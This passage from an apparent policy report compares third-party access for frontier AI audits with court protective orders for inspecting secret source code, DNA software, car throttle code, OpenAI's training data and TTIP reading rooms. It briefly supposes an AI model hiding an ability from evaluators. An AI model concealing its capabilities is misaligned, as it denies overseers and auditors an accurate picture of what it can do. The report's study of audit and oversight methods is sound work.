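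Charnock and colleagues complain that neither document makes clear when each kind of access is necessary. They suggest protecting confidentiality with methods borrowed from other industries, such as expiring accounts, records of who opened which files, and on-site rooms for reading the most sensitive documents.

### From access to assurance

Brundage and colleagues instead ask how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what the developer hands over. An assurance level also depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust and how much of the company the audit covers.

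AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. METR assumed that OpenAI's answers to the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were true, while an AAL-2 auditor would need to check more of them, perhaps by reading training records or questioning the staff responsible.

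At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, either technically or organisationally, and they call for research and trials.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internals, training processes, use of computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and level of assurance. To protect secrets, a developer might show certain material only on-site, to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If something is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditors. There is some reason for caution about this, because METR's AI assistants made errors in the Hugging Face investigation that took some time to discover, and an auditor who sees only a summary is much less likely to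 catch such errors. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

Staff from METR and Apollo Research contributed to the proposal, and both organisations would benefit from wider access. But they also know from experience which questions they can't answer under the current arrangements. The word "proportional" is difficult because it leaves the two sides to negotiate how much access a particular audit needs.

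None of these proposals can force a developer to give evaluators access, but some newer laws can. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. In Illinois, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Even in a required audit, an auditor who gets three weeks to prompt the model and a list of unverified answers will have to take much of the company's account on trust.

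## How do courts restrict the inspection of secret source code, and what does that cost?

Source code is the text that programmers write to create a program, often with comments explaining what each part does. Companies usually sell software as object code, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. The law firm Robins Kaplan points out that someone who believes a product uses their patented method therefore usually needs the source code to prove it. A single version of a program can be millions of lines long.

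American courts make each side in a lawsuit share relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. This is awkward when the evidence is a company's most valuable secret and the opponent is a competitor. Judges therefore issue protective orders, which set out who may see the secret and under what conditions. The two sides often negotiate the terms, and the judge signs them. Most of the cases below concern patents or copying, but similar disputes have arisen over DNA-analysis software in *State v. Pickett* and over car software in *Johnson v. Ford* and the Toyota litigation.

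Like an AI evaluator, an expert who inspects code under such an order has limited time to search something very large, usually on a machine that belongs to the company they are investigating, and has to convince other people of what they found.

### A day in a review room

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order that lawyers in software cases use across the country. The order's rules on source code are optional, and the most important ones are in paragraph 9(c).

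Suppose Martin is a software expert working for a small company that accuses a larger one of copying its video-editing program. Before he can see the larger company's code, the smaller company has to send the larger one his CV, a list of everyone who has paid him for expert work in the past five years, and a list of the lawsuits in which he has testified. The larger company then has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches the judge, the larger company has to prove that the risk of letting Martin see the code outweighs the smaller company's need for him.

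Martin inspects the code at the office of the company's lawyers, on a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or to any other computer. The code must be searchable, but he may not copy any of it onto a device. Someone from the company's side may watch him, but only to make sure he doesn't record, copy or transmit the code.

Martin's side can ask for paper copies of limited portions of the code that it needs for his report or for court, but not just because he dislikes reading on a screen. It has to lock the printouts away, may not scan them, and must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code. It has to return or destroy the protected material within 60 days of the end of the case, but the lawyers may keep an archival copy of Martin's report and working papers, even where these contain secrets. An AI evaluator who has to delete every transcript is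 under a stricter rule than this.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware has a *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* that applies when the two sides can't agree on their own terms. The company still supplies the computer, but an independent escrow agent keeps it, and nobody from the company may use it again until discovery ends. This should make it harder for the company to study Martin's searches or interfere with his work.

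The Delaware standard also requires the company to list every file on the machine with its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Martin gets a minimum set of tools, including ones for searching many files at once and comparing two files. If the judge decides that missing files are a problem, the company must add whatever Martin needs to rebuild the program from its code. A failed rebuild could show him that something is missing.

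Delaware is stricter in other ways. Only two outside lawyers and two experts from Martin's side may use the computer, and they can't print anything without the company's agreement or a court order.

### What each rule stops an expert from doing

Many orders are stricter than either model. Andrew Schulman, an attorney and software engineer who examines code for lawsuits, describes the effects in DisputeSoft's *Source Code Protective Orders, From the Perspective of a Source Code Examiner*. DisputeSoft sells the services of expert witnesses, who would benefit from easier access, but Schulman's complaints are specific and he accepts that some restrictions are reasonable. He also recommends Loren and Johnson-Laird's *Computer Software-Related Litigation: Discovery and the Overly-Protective Order* (2012), in which a law professor and a computer scientist discuss many of the same rules.

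The ban on internet access makes it hard for Martin to compare the company's code with public code. Suppose he finds the same 40 lines in both companies' programs. One company may have copied the other, or both may have taken the lines from the same open-source program. Normally, he would check by searching the web for a distinctive name from the code. In the review room, he has to write the name down, search for it on a computer down the hall, and bring the answer back on paper. If he skips this step, he might make a false accusation. The ban has a purpose even when the expert is honest, because a search term can reveal part of the code. The two sides can partly solve the problem by loading the relevant public code onto the review computer beforehand.

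A fixed list of tools can harm the review more, particularly when lawyers agree to it without asking their expert. The review computer often has no working USB port, so Martin can't add tools later. Schulman describes companies that supply their code inside the files of a version-control system, which stores a program's history, but leave out the software that reads those files. Martin could type in a small tool of his own if the computer has a scripting language, but some companies disable the command line, which he would probably need to run it.

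The worst case for Martin would be an order that keeps the two companies' programs on separate computers in separate cities and bans copying between them. He would have to compare the programs using samples and handwritten notes, which Schulman calls a last resort. Such an order can result when lawyers in a copyright case reuse one written for a patent case. An expert in a patent case compares the code with the wording of the patent, so nobody needs to put two programs side by side.

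If Martin can't bring a laptop, he also has to take all his notes by hand. Some orders don't allow him to quote any code in his notes or report, and a few make him paraphrase even function names.

In *Apple v. Samsung* (2013), this kind of rule covered results the experts had generated themselves. Apple wanted to take away printouts produced by "diff", a standard program that lists the differences between two files. The judge refused. In the passage Schulman quotes, the judge reasoned that if the printouts were the experts' notes, they necessarily included source code, and "removal of notes with source code references is prohibited". An expert comparing two programs needs such a list of differences, though the judge may have read the order fairly.

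Apple was on the other side of such a dispute in a patent case the same year. The court let Apple ban phones from the room and require reviewers to take notes on an encrypted computer that it supplied, according to K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. Apple promised to provide a landline.

### How many pages can an expert print?

Limits on printing matter because the printouts are often the only code an expert can use outside the room. *VideoShare, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, illustrates how much code an expert may have to inspect there. According to VideoShare, its expert, Nabil Sarhan, spent five days in San Francisco with more than 2.6 million files. At nine hours a day, he would have had to read about 16 files a second to get through them all. VideoShare had asked to see how Meta organised the files before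 the visit, and to have the internal documentation that Meta gives its own developers. It says that Meta refused both requests.

Sarhan still found about 600 files that he thought showed infringement. But the order limited printing to 325 pages, or roughly half a page per file. He therefore saved a list of the files' names and locations on the review computer, so that VideoShare could choose among them later without sending him back. Meta refused to hand over the list.

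Meta replied that it had provided every tool VideoShare had asked for, and that the order banned electronic notes on that computer. It added that the complaint about poor tools was wrong because Sarhan had found so many files. The judge, Alan Albright, agreed that Sarhan had broken the order. He allowed VideoShare to return once to copy the list by hand or ask for printouts. Meta could then destroy the list.

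VideoShare said the list contained no code. If that's true, handing it over would have done little harm to Meta's secrets. Meta's argument about the rules was stronger, since a company can't rely on a protective order if its opponent may ignore the inconvenient parts. The ruling preserved Sarhan's results but made another trip necessary.

Albright had been more flexible in an earlier case, *MasterObjects v. Facebook*. Williams (2020), in *Judge Albright Rules on Disputed Source Code Protocol*, reports that Albright set a starting limit of 250 printed pages, with no more than 25 consecutive. He allowed 200 pages of notes, rather than the 100 Facebook had wanted, and let the reviewers type them. He left room to raise both limits if necessary.

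Other judges have disliked fixed limits. In *Farstone v. Apple* (2014), Apple wanted the court to presume that printing more than 30 pages was excessive. The court rejected Apple's numerical limits as arbitrary, according to K&L Gates.

Even without a page limit on printouts, an expert may have to justify each request. In *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc.* (2018), the Northern District of California refused to order printouts for Ubiquiti's expert, who apparently hadn't looked at the code on a screen first. Ubiquiti argued that it was unreasonable to make him travel to California. The judge answered that Ubiquiti had agreed to inspections there and had to abide by that, but could ask again with better reasons.

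### Going home at six o'clock

Schulman says the room is typically open Monday to Friday, nine to six. These hours make it difficult for an expert to follow up on what Schulman calls "2AM brainstorms". The room is also often in a different city from the expert, so every visit means paying for flights and hotels. An expert who thinks of a new explanation on the flight home may have to decide whether it's worth another trip. Albright reduced travel costs in *MasterObjects* by making Facebook bring all the code to one place, with MasterObjects paying for the travel.

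The hours matter much more when the order also bans analysis outside the room. Under that rule, Martin can't take his printed pages back to the hotel to read carefully. If a colleague will testify in his place, she can't study the pages in her own office. Schulman struggles to think of a legitimate reason for this rule, except perhaps to discourage printing. That seems right, because once the company has released a page on paper, a ban on analyzing it elsewhere adds very little security.

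The restrictions can hurt the expert again at trial. Schulman imagines the company's lawyer asking why anyone should believe an expert who saw only part of the code, when the company's own expert saw all of it. He adds that experts may hesitate to complain about the restrictions because a complaint would help the lawyer make that argument. AI evaluators could also be reluctant to report restrictions, since every limitation they admit makes their conclusions look weaker.

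### What a print request gives away

The company normally reviews the pages an expert wants before handing them over. If Martin asks for 30 pages about how the program compresses video and none about sound, the company's lawyers can guess his argument and start preparing a reply. This gives him a reason to delay printing as long as possible. But then he'll have less time to study the pages, and if he has chosen the wrong ones, it may be too late to ask for others.

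The company can also learn about the other side's experts. A side in a lawsuit usually doesn't have to disclose consultants who won't testify, but the CV rule forces it to reveal who they are and what they specialise in. Some orders also allow the company to inspect or copy the expert's handwritten notes.

AI evaluators have the same problem when they have to request records one batch at a time, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Each request gives the developer a clue about what the evaluator suspects.

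### Do companies use the rules as a weapon?

Bob Zeidman, an expert witness with his own consulting firm, accuses some parties with weak cases of using the network ban to get rid of software that would expose them (*Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis*, IPWatchdog, July 2026).

One of Zeidman's tools breaks two programs into small pieces and collects the pieces that match. It sends the matches to Google in alphabetical order, over an encrypted connection, to find out which are already public. He argues that even someone who intercepted them would get only jumbled fragments, and that nearly every software company keeps its code in online storage anyway. Without such tools, he says, a case can depend on which side hired the more persuasive expert.

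In one dispute, the opposing lawyers persuaded a judge to exclude a code-comparison tool because it could access the internet. But the computer had no internet connection, and according to Zeidman, every tool on the lawyers' own approved list had the same ability. He says the code-comparison tool was the only one they kept out.

Zeidman doesn't name the case, and he has a professional interest in getting such tools accepted. Still, if his account is accurate, the objection made no sense as a security measure, because there was no connection over which the tool could send anything.

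Schulman also suspects that some law firms insist on restrictions to make the inspection slow and expensive, or to impress their own clients. Some ban coffee from the review room and then relax the rules when the client isn't there. A colleague told him that in *Bedrock v. Google*, the court cleared the room whenever a lawyer showed the source code, although the code came from the freely available Linux system with some changes by Google. In principle, a company that wants a protective order has to show specifically how disclosure would harm it. Schulman thinks courts tend to forget this when they hear the words "source code".

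There are good reasons for some of the restrictions, though. Like AI evaluators, experts often work for rival companies and can't forget what they have seen, and the opponent may also be a direct competitor. DisputeSoft's *Source Code Protective Orders*, an article comparing patent cases with other disputes, explains that a competitor could use secret code to work out how to get around a patent, while a patent owner could use it to widen its own claims. An optional rule in the Northern District of California's model order addresses this by barring anyone who has seen the secret material from helping to obtain related patents until two years after the case ends.

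Schulman concedes that some restrictions are a response to companies' opponents demanding far more code than they need, and he advises lawyers to ask for particular files where possible.

The courts' main protection against bad restrictions is that either side can ask the judge to change them. The California model order preserves this right. Albright was willing to raise his limits in *MasterObjects*, and in *VideoShare* he found a way to save the work even though the expert had broken the rules. An AI evaluator with a private contract usually has no equivalent. If the developer refuses a tool or an extra week, the evaluator can accept the refusal, complain publicly if the contract allows it, or withdraw.

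Better offline tools could also prevent some of the arguments. Peter Fry, another code reviewer, commented on Zeidman's article that capable AI coding models can now run on a local machine. In the same discussion, Schulman shared a preliminary chart matching public code to a patent, which such a model had produced on a single graphics card. He admitted that the chart wasn't perfect. But a company that allowed such software in the room would give the expert a lot of help without connecting the computer to anything.

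### How OpenAI's opponents searched its training data

In 2024, lawyers applied these methods to ChatGPT's training data. Several authors, including Sarah Silverman and Paul Tremblay, had sued OpenAI in California for copyright infringement, and the two sides agreed on a way to inspect the data. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never let an outside party see the data before.

The rules for inspecting OpenAI's data were close to those for source code. The Hollywood Reporter (2024) described a secured computer with no network connection at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They couldn't bring computers, phones or cameras, and they couldn't copy the data. OpenAI could let them type notes on a computer. The authors' lawyers would transfer those notes to another device at the end of each day while OpenAI's representatives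 watched. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted the agreement on these rules.

The court later expanded the authors' access by ordering OpenAI to produce one complete dataset, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had wanted to limit them to 20,000 words of it, arguing that handing over everything would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The judge required the two sides to file an updated security plan and let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details out of the public record.

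The inspection in the *New York Times* case went less smoothly. The *Times*, the *Daily News* and other publishers wanted to know how many of their articles OpenAI had used. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court in New York that it didn't have tools to search its training data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The judge called this "a very, very tightly controlled environment" and ordered OpenAI to set it up, according to a later motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026). The publishers' main law firms had no offices in San Francisco.

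OpenAI also supplied two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a larger one. The publishers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching, starting on November 1. On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines, according to a letter from the publishers to the court, reported in TechCrunch's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, which the publishers needed to make sense of it. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) put the loss at a week's worth of results. The publishers wrote in the letter that they had "no reason to believe" OpenAI erased the data on purpose, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*.

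OpenAI answered on November 22 that the publishers had caused the problem by asking for a change to the machine's configuration. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) reports that the two sides then argued over whether OpenAI had deleted the data or only reformatted it, in which case the publishers could run the searches again.

Whoever was to blame, the publishers had stored their work on a machine that OpenAI controlled, and apparently had no complete copy of their own. Sarhan's list was stuck on Meta's computer for the same reason. A court order that bans copying secret material can easily leave inspectors without a backup of their own work.

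In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the court about the searches. They say an OpenAI employee's testimony in April 2026 revealed that the company had been able to search its training data all along and had already looked for their content. By July, the dispute over evidence had produced at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings.

The public version of the motion blacks out most of that testimony, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the past but did not immediately respond to this motion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), which first appeared in the *Times*.

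The publishers want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the sandbox. They say the judge ordered this arrangement on the understanding that the searches would be just as cumbersome for OpenAI. If they are right, their experts flew across the country to use OpenAI's laptops for searches OpenAI could have run itself.

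## What have software experts found when they could run the code?

Experts can investigate suspected copying mostly by comparing source code. To check whether a program gives correct answers, they usually want to run it on difficult inputs as well as read the code. Experts have asked to do this in lawsuits over DNA software, a breathalyzer and car throttles. Their opponents make the serious argument that people find faults in such programs by testing them, so nobody outside the company needs to see the code.

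### What the maker of TrueAllele offered

New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Police had recovered guns and a ski mask, but some of the DNA on them was too scarce or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so the State sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to one of the guns and the mask.

TrueAllele produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if a random person's is. In a mixture, fragments from several people overlap, some go missing and others come from contamination. The program therefore depends on a statistical model with many assumptions. Pickett's lawyers wanted Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, to check whether the code implemented that model correctly.

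Cybergenetics offered an inspection on stricter terms than those of most review rooms. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the company would choose the time and place, a representative would supervise, and a camera would record everything. Adams would have to hand over his notes afterwards. Any breach would cost him an automatic $1,000,000. He told the court what the terms would do to his work:

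| Term | Effect, according to Adams |
|---|---|
| No compiling the code (turning it into a working program) or running it | Rules out a rigorous inspection |
| Handwritten notes only; no internet or removable storage | Makes it hard to document the inspection and collect material to show the court |
| No email | Limits his consultation with experts in biology, statistics and software development |
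| Automatic liability for any breach | Deters any expert from accepting the job |

Cybergenetics later dropped its claim to the notes, and the State offered to hold the inspection at the prosecutor's office. But Adams would still have to write everything by hand. The State also kept the penalty and wanted the defense to carry $3 million in liability insurance.

Pickett's lawyers made a counter-offer that protected the code fairly well. Adams would work on a stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics, and nobody with a stake in a competing product could take part. But he could use whatever software he needed and take screenshots of relevant lines for his report. The two sides postponed the court argument at least seven times while they tried to agree.

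### Eight and a half years of reading

Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, told the court that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code. He estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through it, which is 17,000 hours at about 2,000 working hours a year.

Perlin was arguing that the defense didn't need the code. The appeals judges used his figure against him, because permission to read the code is of little use if reading it takes more than eight years. A real review would take less time, since an expert would read only the calculations that mattered. But the expert would need search tools to find them quickly, and would probably have to run them to check any suspicions.

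In February 2021, the judges ruled that Pickett was entitled to the code under a protective order, along with design documents, test records, bug reports and a log of changes. They left the exact terms to the trial judge but criticised the penalty and the handwriting rule. They pointed out that the Northern District of California's model order has no financial penalty, although that court handles some of the most valuable patent cases in the world.

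The State had argued that 36 validation studies already showed that TrueAllele was reliable. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those. Upturn, a non-profit organisation that supported Pickett, noted in its brief that the version of TrueAllele used in his case was newer than every study that the State and Cybergenetics had cited. A change made after the studies could therefore have introduced an error that none of them would have caught.

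Eighteen other courts had refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges gave those refusals little weight because none of the courts had checked whether the code did what Cybergenetics said. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* called this unfair because several of the courts had held hearings on the question. Nebraska's supreme court had also considered Adams's testimony before deciding that the validation studies were enough.

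### What the defense experts did with the code

In April 2021, the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused the State's request for another appeal (*State v. Pickett*, 2021). Meanwhile, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania was dealing with the same dispute in the case of Lafon Ellis. Cybergenetics had said it wasn't willing to disclose the code there either, though it proposed terms in case the court ordered it to (*United States v. Lafon Ellis*, 2021).

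The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that the defense teams in both cases were surprised to learn they would get only a read-only iPad, a pen and some paper, but then won access to an electronic copy that they could run and test themselves. Matthews (2022), a computer scientist who had supported Pickett's request, told defense lawyers that the order in Ellis's case also covered the outside code libraries that TrueAllele depended on.

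Ellis pleaded guilty, and the best public clue to what his experts found comes from a later case, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (FindLaw). Anderson had also asked for TrueAllele's code. In March 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey refused, saying he already had enough to test the program. The government had given his lawyers access to the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 DNA profiles and a log of changes to the code. Cybergenetics had also run the evidence through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar likelihood ratios.

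One of Anderson's experts had reviewed the code in Ellis's case. The judges observed in a footnote that he hadn't named a single flaw from that review, and they took this as a sign that Anderson didn't need the code. That inference is reasonable but not very strong. The expert had wanted more access than he got, and Anderson's lawyers hadn't asked the court in Ellis's case to relax its protective order so that he could discuss any problems. He may have found nothing, or found something he wasn't free to mention. An AI evaluator's silence after signing a confidentiality agreement is just as hard to interpret.

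The two appeals courts also answered different legal questions. The New Jersey judges asked whether scientists in the relevant fields, including computer science, generally accepted TrueAllele. The federal judges asked whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear about, and they counted its testability in TrueAllele's favour. Neither ruling establishes that the code is free of serious errors.

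### Do people find faults by reading or by testing?

After the New Jersey ruling, the prosecutors argued that testers, not code reviewers, had found the problems in two similar DNA programs, STRmix and FST. Cybergenetics agreed in *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) and said that it already let defendants test TrueAllele for free. Perlin added that the text of the code "isn't used in testing". The Attorney General of New Jersey claimed that blind review of source code had never uncovered an error in this kind of software.

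The evidence from STRmix mostly supports them. The New Jersey judges had written that analysts discovered STRmix's errors after a court forced the company to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) replied that this was wrong. It knew of 14 coding errors in released versions. Users or its own staff had noticed three because the program gave odd results. They had found the other 11 by calculating the program's intermediate results separately and comparing the two sets of numbers. Outside experts had inspected the code three times and missed errors.

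STRmix also disputed how much harm the errors had done. The judges had repeated a claim that one error produced false results in 60 criminal cases in Queensland, Australia. The company said the laboratory had to issue new statements in only 24 cases, all before they came to court, and that some of the new statements gave exactly the same likelihood ratio as before.

This is the company's own account, but even the judges accepted elsewhere in their opinion that testing had caught the errors first. The three failed inspections are harder to interpret. STRmix normally shows its code under a non-disclosure agreement, and the Attorney General of New Jersey describes its restrictions as similar to those Cybergenetics wanted. If the inspectors had to work under such terms, the terms may explain their failure as much as the limits of code review do.

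Two other DNA programs, Lab Retriever and EuroForMix, are better evidence for the objection. Anyone can read their code, yet people also found their errors through testing, according to an article by STRmix's developers.

New York City's medical examiner developed FST and used it in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the city to let the defense in a murder case see the code, and Adams examined it. He reported that the program didn't follow the method used in its validation studies. It also contained an undocumented function that could drop some of the DNA locations from the calculation without notifying the user. A published extract shows that the program removed a row of data if certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division concluded that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt as a result.

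The Attorney General of New Jersey disputed nearly all of this. According to the article by STRmix's developers, the function was largely harmless, and someone "rediscovered" it by testing before confirming it in the code. The laboratory's chief said the city had replaced FST to keep up with changing FBI standards and compared this to upgrading a vehicle. In 2020, a federal appeals court upheld the use of FST evidence in another case, although Adams had testified against the program.

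It is hard to tell from this how much damage the function did, or whether Adams first noticed it in the code or in the results. But both sides agree that it existed and nobody had documented it. Testing might have revealed some odd-looking results, but an outsider would still have needed the code to learn that the program was discarding data, and under what rule.

The objection is weakest for the Alcotest, a breathalyzer that police used in New Jersey. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's supreme court made the manufacturer, Draeger, disclose its code for independent review. The reviewers found significant errors. According to a group of defense lawyers who supported Pickett, two of the errors affected how prosecutors had used the results. The Attorney General's claim about code review was only about DNA software, so it doesn't cover this case.

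The Alcotest is also easier to test than TrueAllele, because someone can compare a breath test with a blood sample from the same person, but nobody can look up the true likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program picks out the right ones, which should catch gross errors. But if the ratio of 11.5 trillion in Anderson's case were a thousand times too high, that would be much harder to discover this way. AI evaluators have a similar difficulty when they suspect a model of hiding an ability, because they have no independent measure of what it can do.

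Reading code and testing it also work best together. In the usual process described in the article by STRmix's developers, a test produces an unusual result, and someone then looks for the cause in the relevant part of the code. Cybergenetics' original offer separated these steps, so Pickett's side could run the finished program without seeing its code, or read the code without running it.

### Should an expert be allowed to change the code?

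A lawsuit against Ford raised the further question of whether experts may edit a program to see how it fails. Drivers claimed that faults in the electronic throttle control had made some cars built between 2002 and 2010 accelerate without warning. Their expert, Nigel Jones, wanted a copy of the code that he could edit, but Ford wanted to limit the experts to reading and searching it.

A June 2015 order in *Johnson et al v. Ford Motor Company*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, includes both sides' arguments. Jones said that a skilled engineer can read and understand about 100 lines of code a day, which is close to Perlin's estimate for TrueAllele. Jones assumed that Ford had about a million lines, which would take one engineer 10,000 working days, or roughly 40 years, at that rate.

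Jones preferred to read part of the code, guess how it might fail and then try to make it fail in a simulator, which runs the software without the car. In some tests, he would rewrite a few lines to force particular values into the program, a technique called fault injection. He explained that a frayed wire, a loose connection or interference from a cell tower could produce almost any signal, and that some of these faults are very difficult to create in physical hardware.

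Ford's expert, John Kelly, agreed that the drivers' side should form a hypothesis from the code and test it. But he wanted them to test the software as Ford had built it, on the real control unit, by applying voltages to its pins or corrupting parts of its memory. He argued that once Jones had edited the code, he would no longer be testing the program in the drivers' cars. Kelly added that with thousands of files, it could become "next to impossible" to tell which versions had gone into a test. Jones replied that he could always identify his changes with tracking software.

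Kelly had the better argument about what would count as proof. If an edited program fails, someone still has to show that the original can fail in the same way. But Jones's method could be an easy way to find out which failures were worth trying to reproduce on real hardware. AI evaluators who fine-tune a model to reveal an ability face the same question, and may still need to show that someone could bring out that ability in the model customers use.

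The court sided with Ford on editing for the time being. It found that most of what Jones had demonstrated would work on read-only code, and the drivers' experts hadn't looked at the code yet.

### Fifty tools or six?

The drivers' side did much better on tools. It had requested about fifty, and Ford accepted six, including programs for comparing and encrypting files and Ford's own analysis tools. Ford objected to any compiler, even though compilers warn of certain errors and the debugger needed compiled code. The court allowed a compiler similar to Ford's and every requested tool that worked with read-only code.

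Ford had complained that some of the tools duplicated each other. Several were for static analysis, searching code for likely faults without running it. The court answered by quoting NASA engineers who had used a range of such tools on Toyota's software and found "remarkably little overlap in the set of warnings". An expert with only one of these tools could therefore miss many faults that another would catch, so a short list of approved software can be a serious restriction even if every program on it is good.

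If the experts wanted a tool that wasn't on the list, they had to tell Ford ten business days in advance. If Ford objected, they had to wait for an agreement or a ruling. Two weeks is a long time to wait to try an idea, and the notice, like a request for printouts, could reveal the idea to Ford. Still, the experts could ask for new tools after they had seen the code, which a fixed list doesn't allow.

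Nearly all the tools had to create new files on the computer, though not edit Ford's code, so a "read-only" rule that banned all writing to the disk would have made most of them useless. The drivers' side also said Ford's simulators would work with read-only code, but Ford said they wouldn't, which left some doubt about whether Jones could use one of his most important tools.

The court told the experts to begin with the 2005 Explorer and the 2005 Mustang. They had already reproduced sudden acceleration in tests on those two models, without access to the code. Combining the methods this way was sensible because the tests gave the experts an idea of where to start reading the code.

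### Two reviews of Toyota's software

Two teams examined Toyota's throttle software and came to different conclusions, which seems to make the case a natural experiment. NASA's engineers reviewed the software for the American car-safety regulator and reported in 2011 finding no electronic fault that would explain the dangerous cases of sudden acceleration. Michael Barr, an expert for drivers who were suing Toyota, reviewed it later and told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that defects in the software could make a car accelerate on its own.

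Both teams could do more than read the code. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia notes that NASA used several static analysis tools and Simulink, a program for simulating and testing systems. NASA's engineers chose some tools that Toyota didn't use because these might catch faults that Toyota's checks had missed. Barr also had static analysis tools, along with a compiler and a simulator from Green Hills.

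Too many other things differed between the two reviews to conclude that Barr found more because he had better access. NASA was advising a regulator, while Barr was working for one side in a lawsuit and had a reason to look for defects that would help it. Barr could also build on the detailed account NASA had already published of its methods and results. And the two conclusions don't directly contradict each other, because one team can show that software was capable of causing an accident even if another failed to find the cause of a set of accidents.

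The public record also doesn't fully show what Barr's side was allowed to do. The *Case Protective Order* (2018), a published copy of the court's 2011 rules for inspecting Toyota's code, shows that the experts worked under monitoring in a secure room at a place both sides had agreed on, but much of the rest of the document is blacked out. The court in the Ford case wanted to use the Toyota rules as a guide, but even it couldn't tell whether the drivers' experts had been free to edit the code.

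## What could legislators learn in secure reading rooms?

Legislators usually use secure reading rooms to read documents rather than test software, so their job should be easier than that of the experts in those lawsuits, even though they can't take copies away. Some proposals for AI evaluation would use similar rooms for a developer's most sensitive documents, so it matters how much people have learned in them.

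The best-documented rooms held drafts of the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement that the European Union and the United States began negotiating in 2013. The most sensitive drafts were the "consolidated texts", which put the EU's and the US's proposed wording side by side. The US had asked the EU to keep these confidential.

The European Commission, which negotiated TTIP for the EU, at first sent reports on the talks to member governments electronically. According to The Independent's *TTIP controversy*, the Commission stopped doing this in July 2015, after a series of leaks. It complained that the documents had reached the databases of national parliaments, where hundreds of people had "uncontrolled access". Politicians and officials then had to go to a room in Brussels to read the reports.

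At that stage, only accredited officials and a limited number of members of the European Parliament could see the consolidated texts. In late 2015, the US and the EU agreed to extend access to every member of the European Parliament and of the national parliaments (Puccio, *TTIP*, 2016).

### The rules in Brussels and Berlin

The European Parliament's *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* set out the procedure for using the reading room in Brussels. Members had to read and sign a security briefing, then book a slot of up to two hours. The room had two seats but normally admitted one reader at a time. An official recorded when each reader arrived and left, and stayed in the room throughout. Readers signed a solemn declaration that they understood the secrecy rules, and left their phones in a locker. They couldn't use a computer, but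 they could take notes by hand on watermarked paper and keep them afterwards.

The member states agreed on similar rules for their own rooms. The Council of the European Union's *Improving access of Member States to certain classified documents* (2015) allowed handwritten notes as long as the notes did not amount to a copy of the document.

The German room opened in the economics ministry in Berlin on February 1, 2016, and the investigative newsroom Correctiv describes stricter conditions there. It opened twice a day for two hours, and up to eight members of parliament (MPs) could read on computers with no internet connection. They could take notes but not copy quotations, and they could not speak publicly about the contents or quote them in parliamentary debates. Katharina Dröge, a Green MP, said that anyone who made the contents public could go to prison (von Hein, 2016, *TTIP reading room*).

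The ban on quotations is a serious restriction because the exact wording of a trade agreement determines what governments have to do. If an MP read that governments "may" consult industry before passing a law but wrote "will" in their notes, the notes would record an option as an obligation. The MP would have no way to catch the mistake without going back to the room.

### Twenty-four seconds a page

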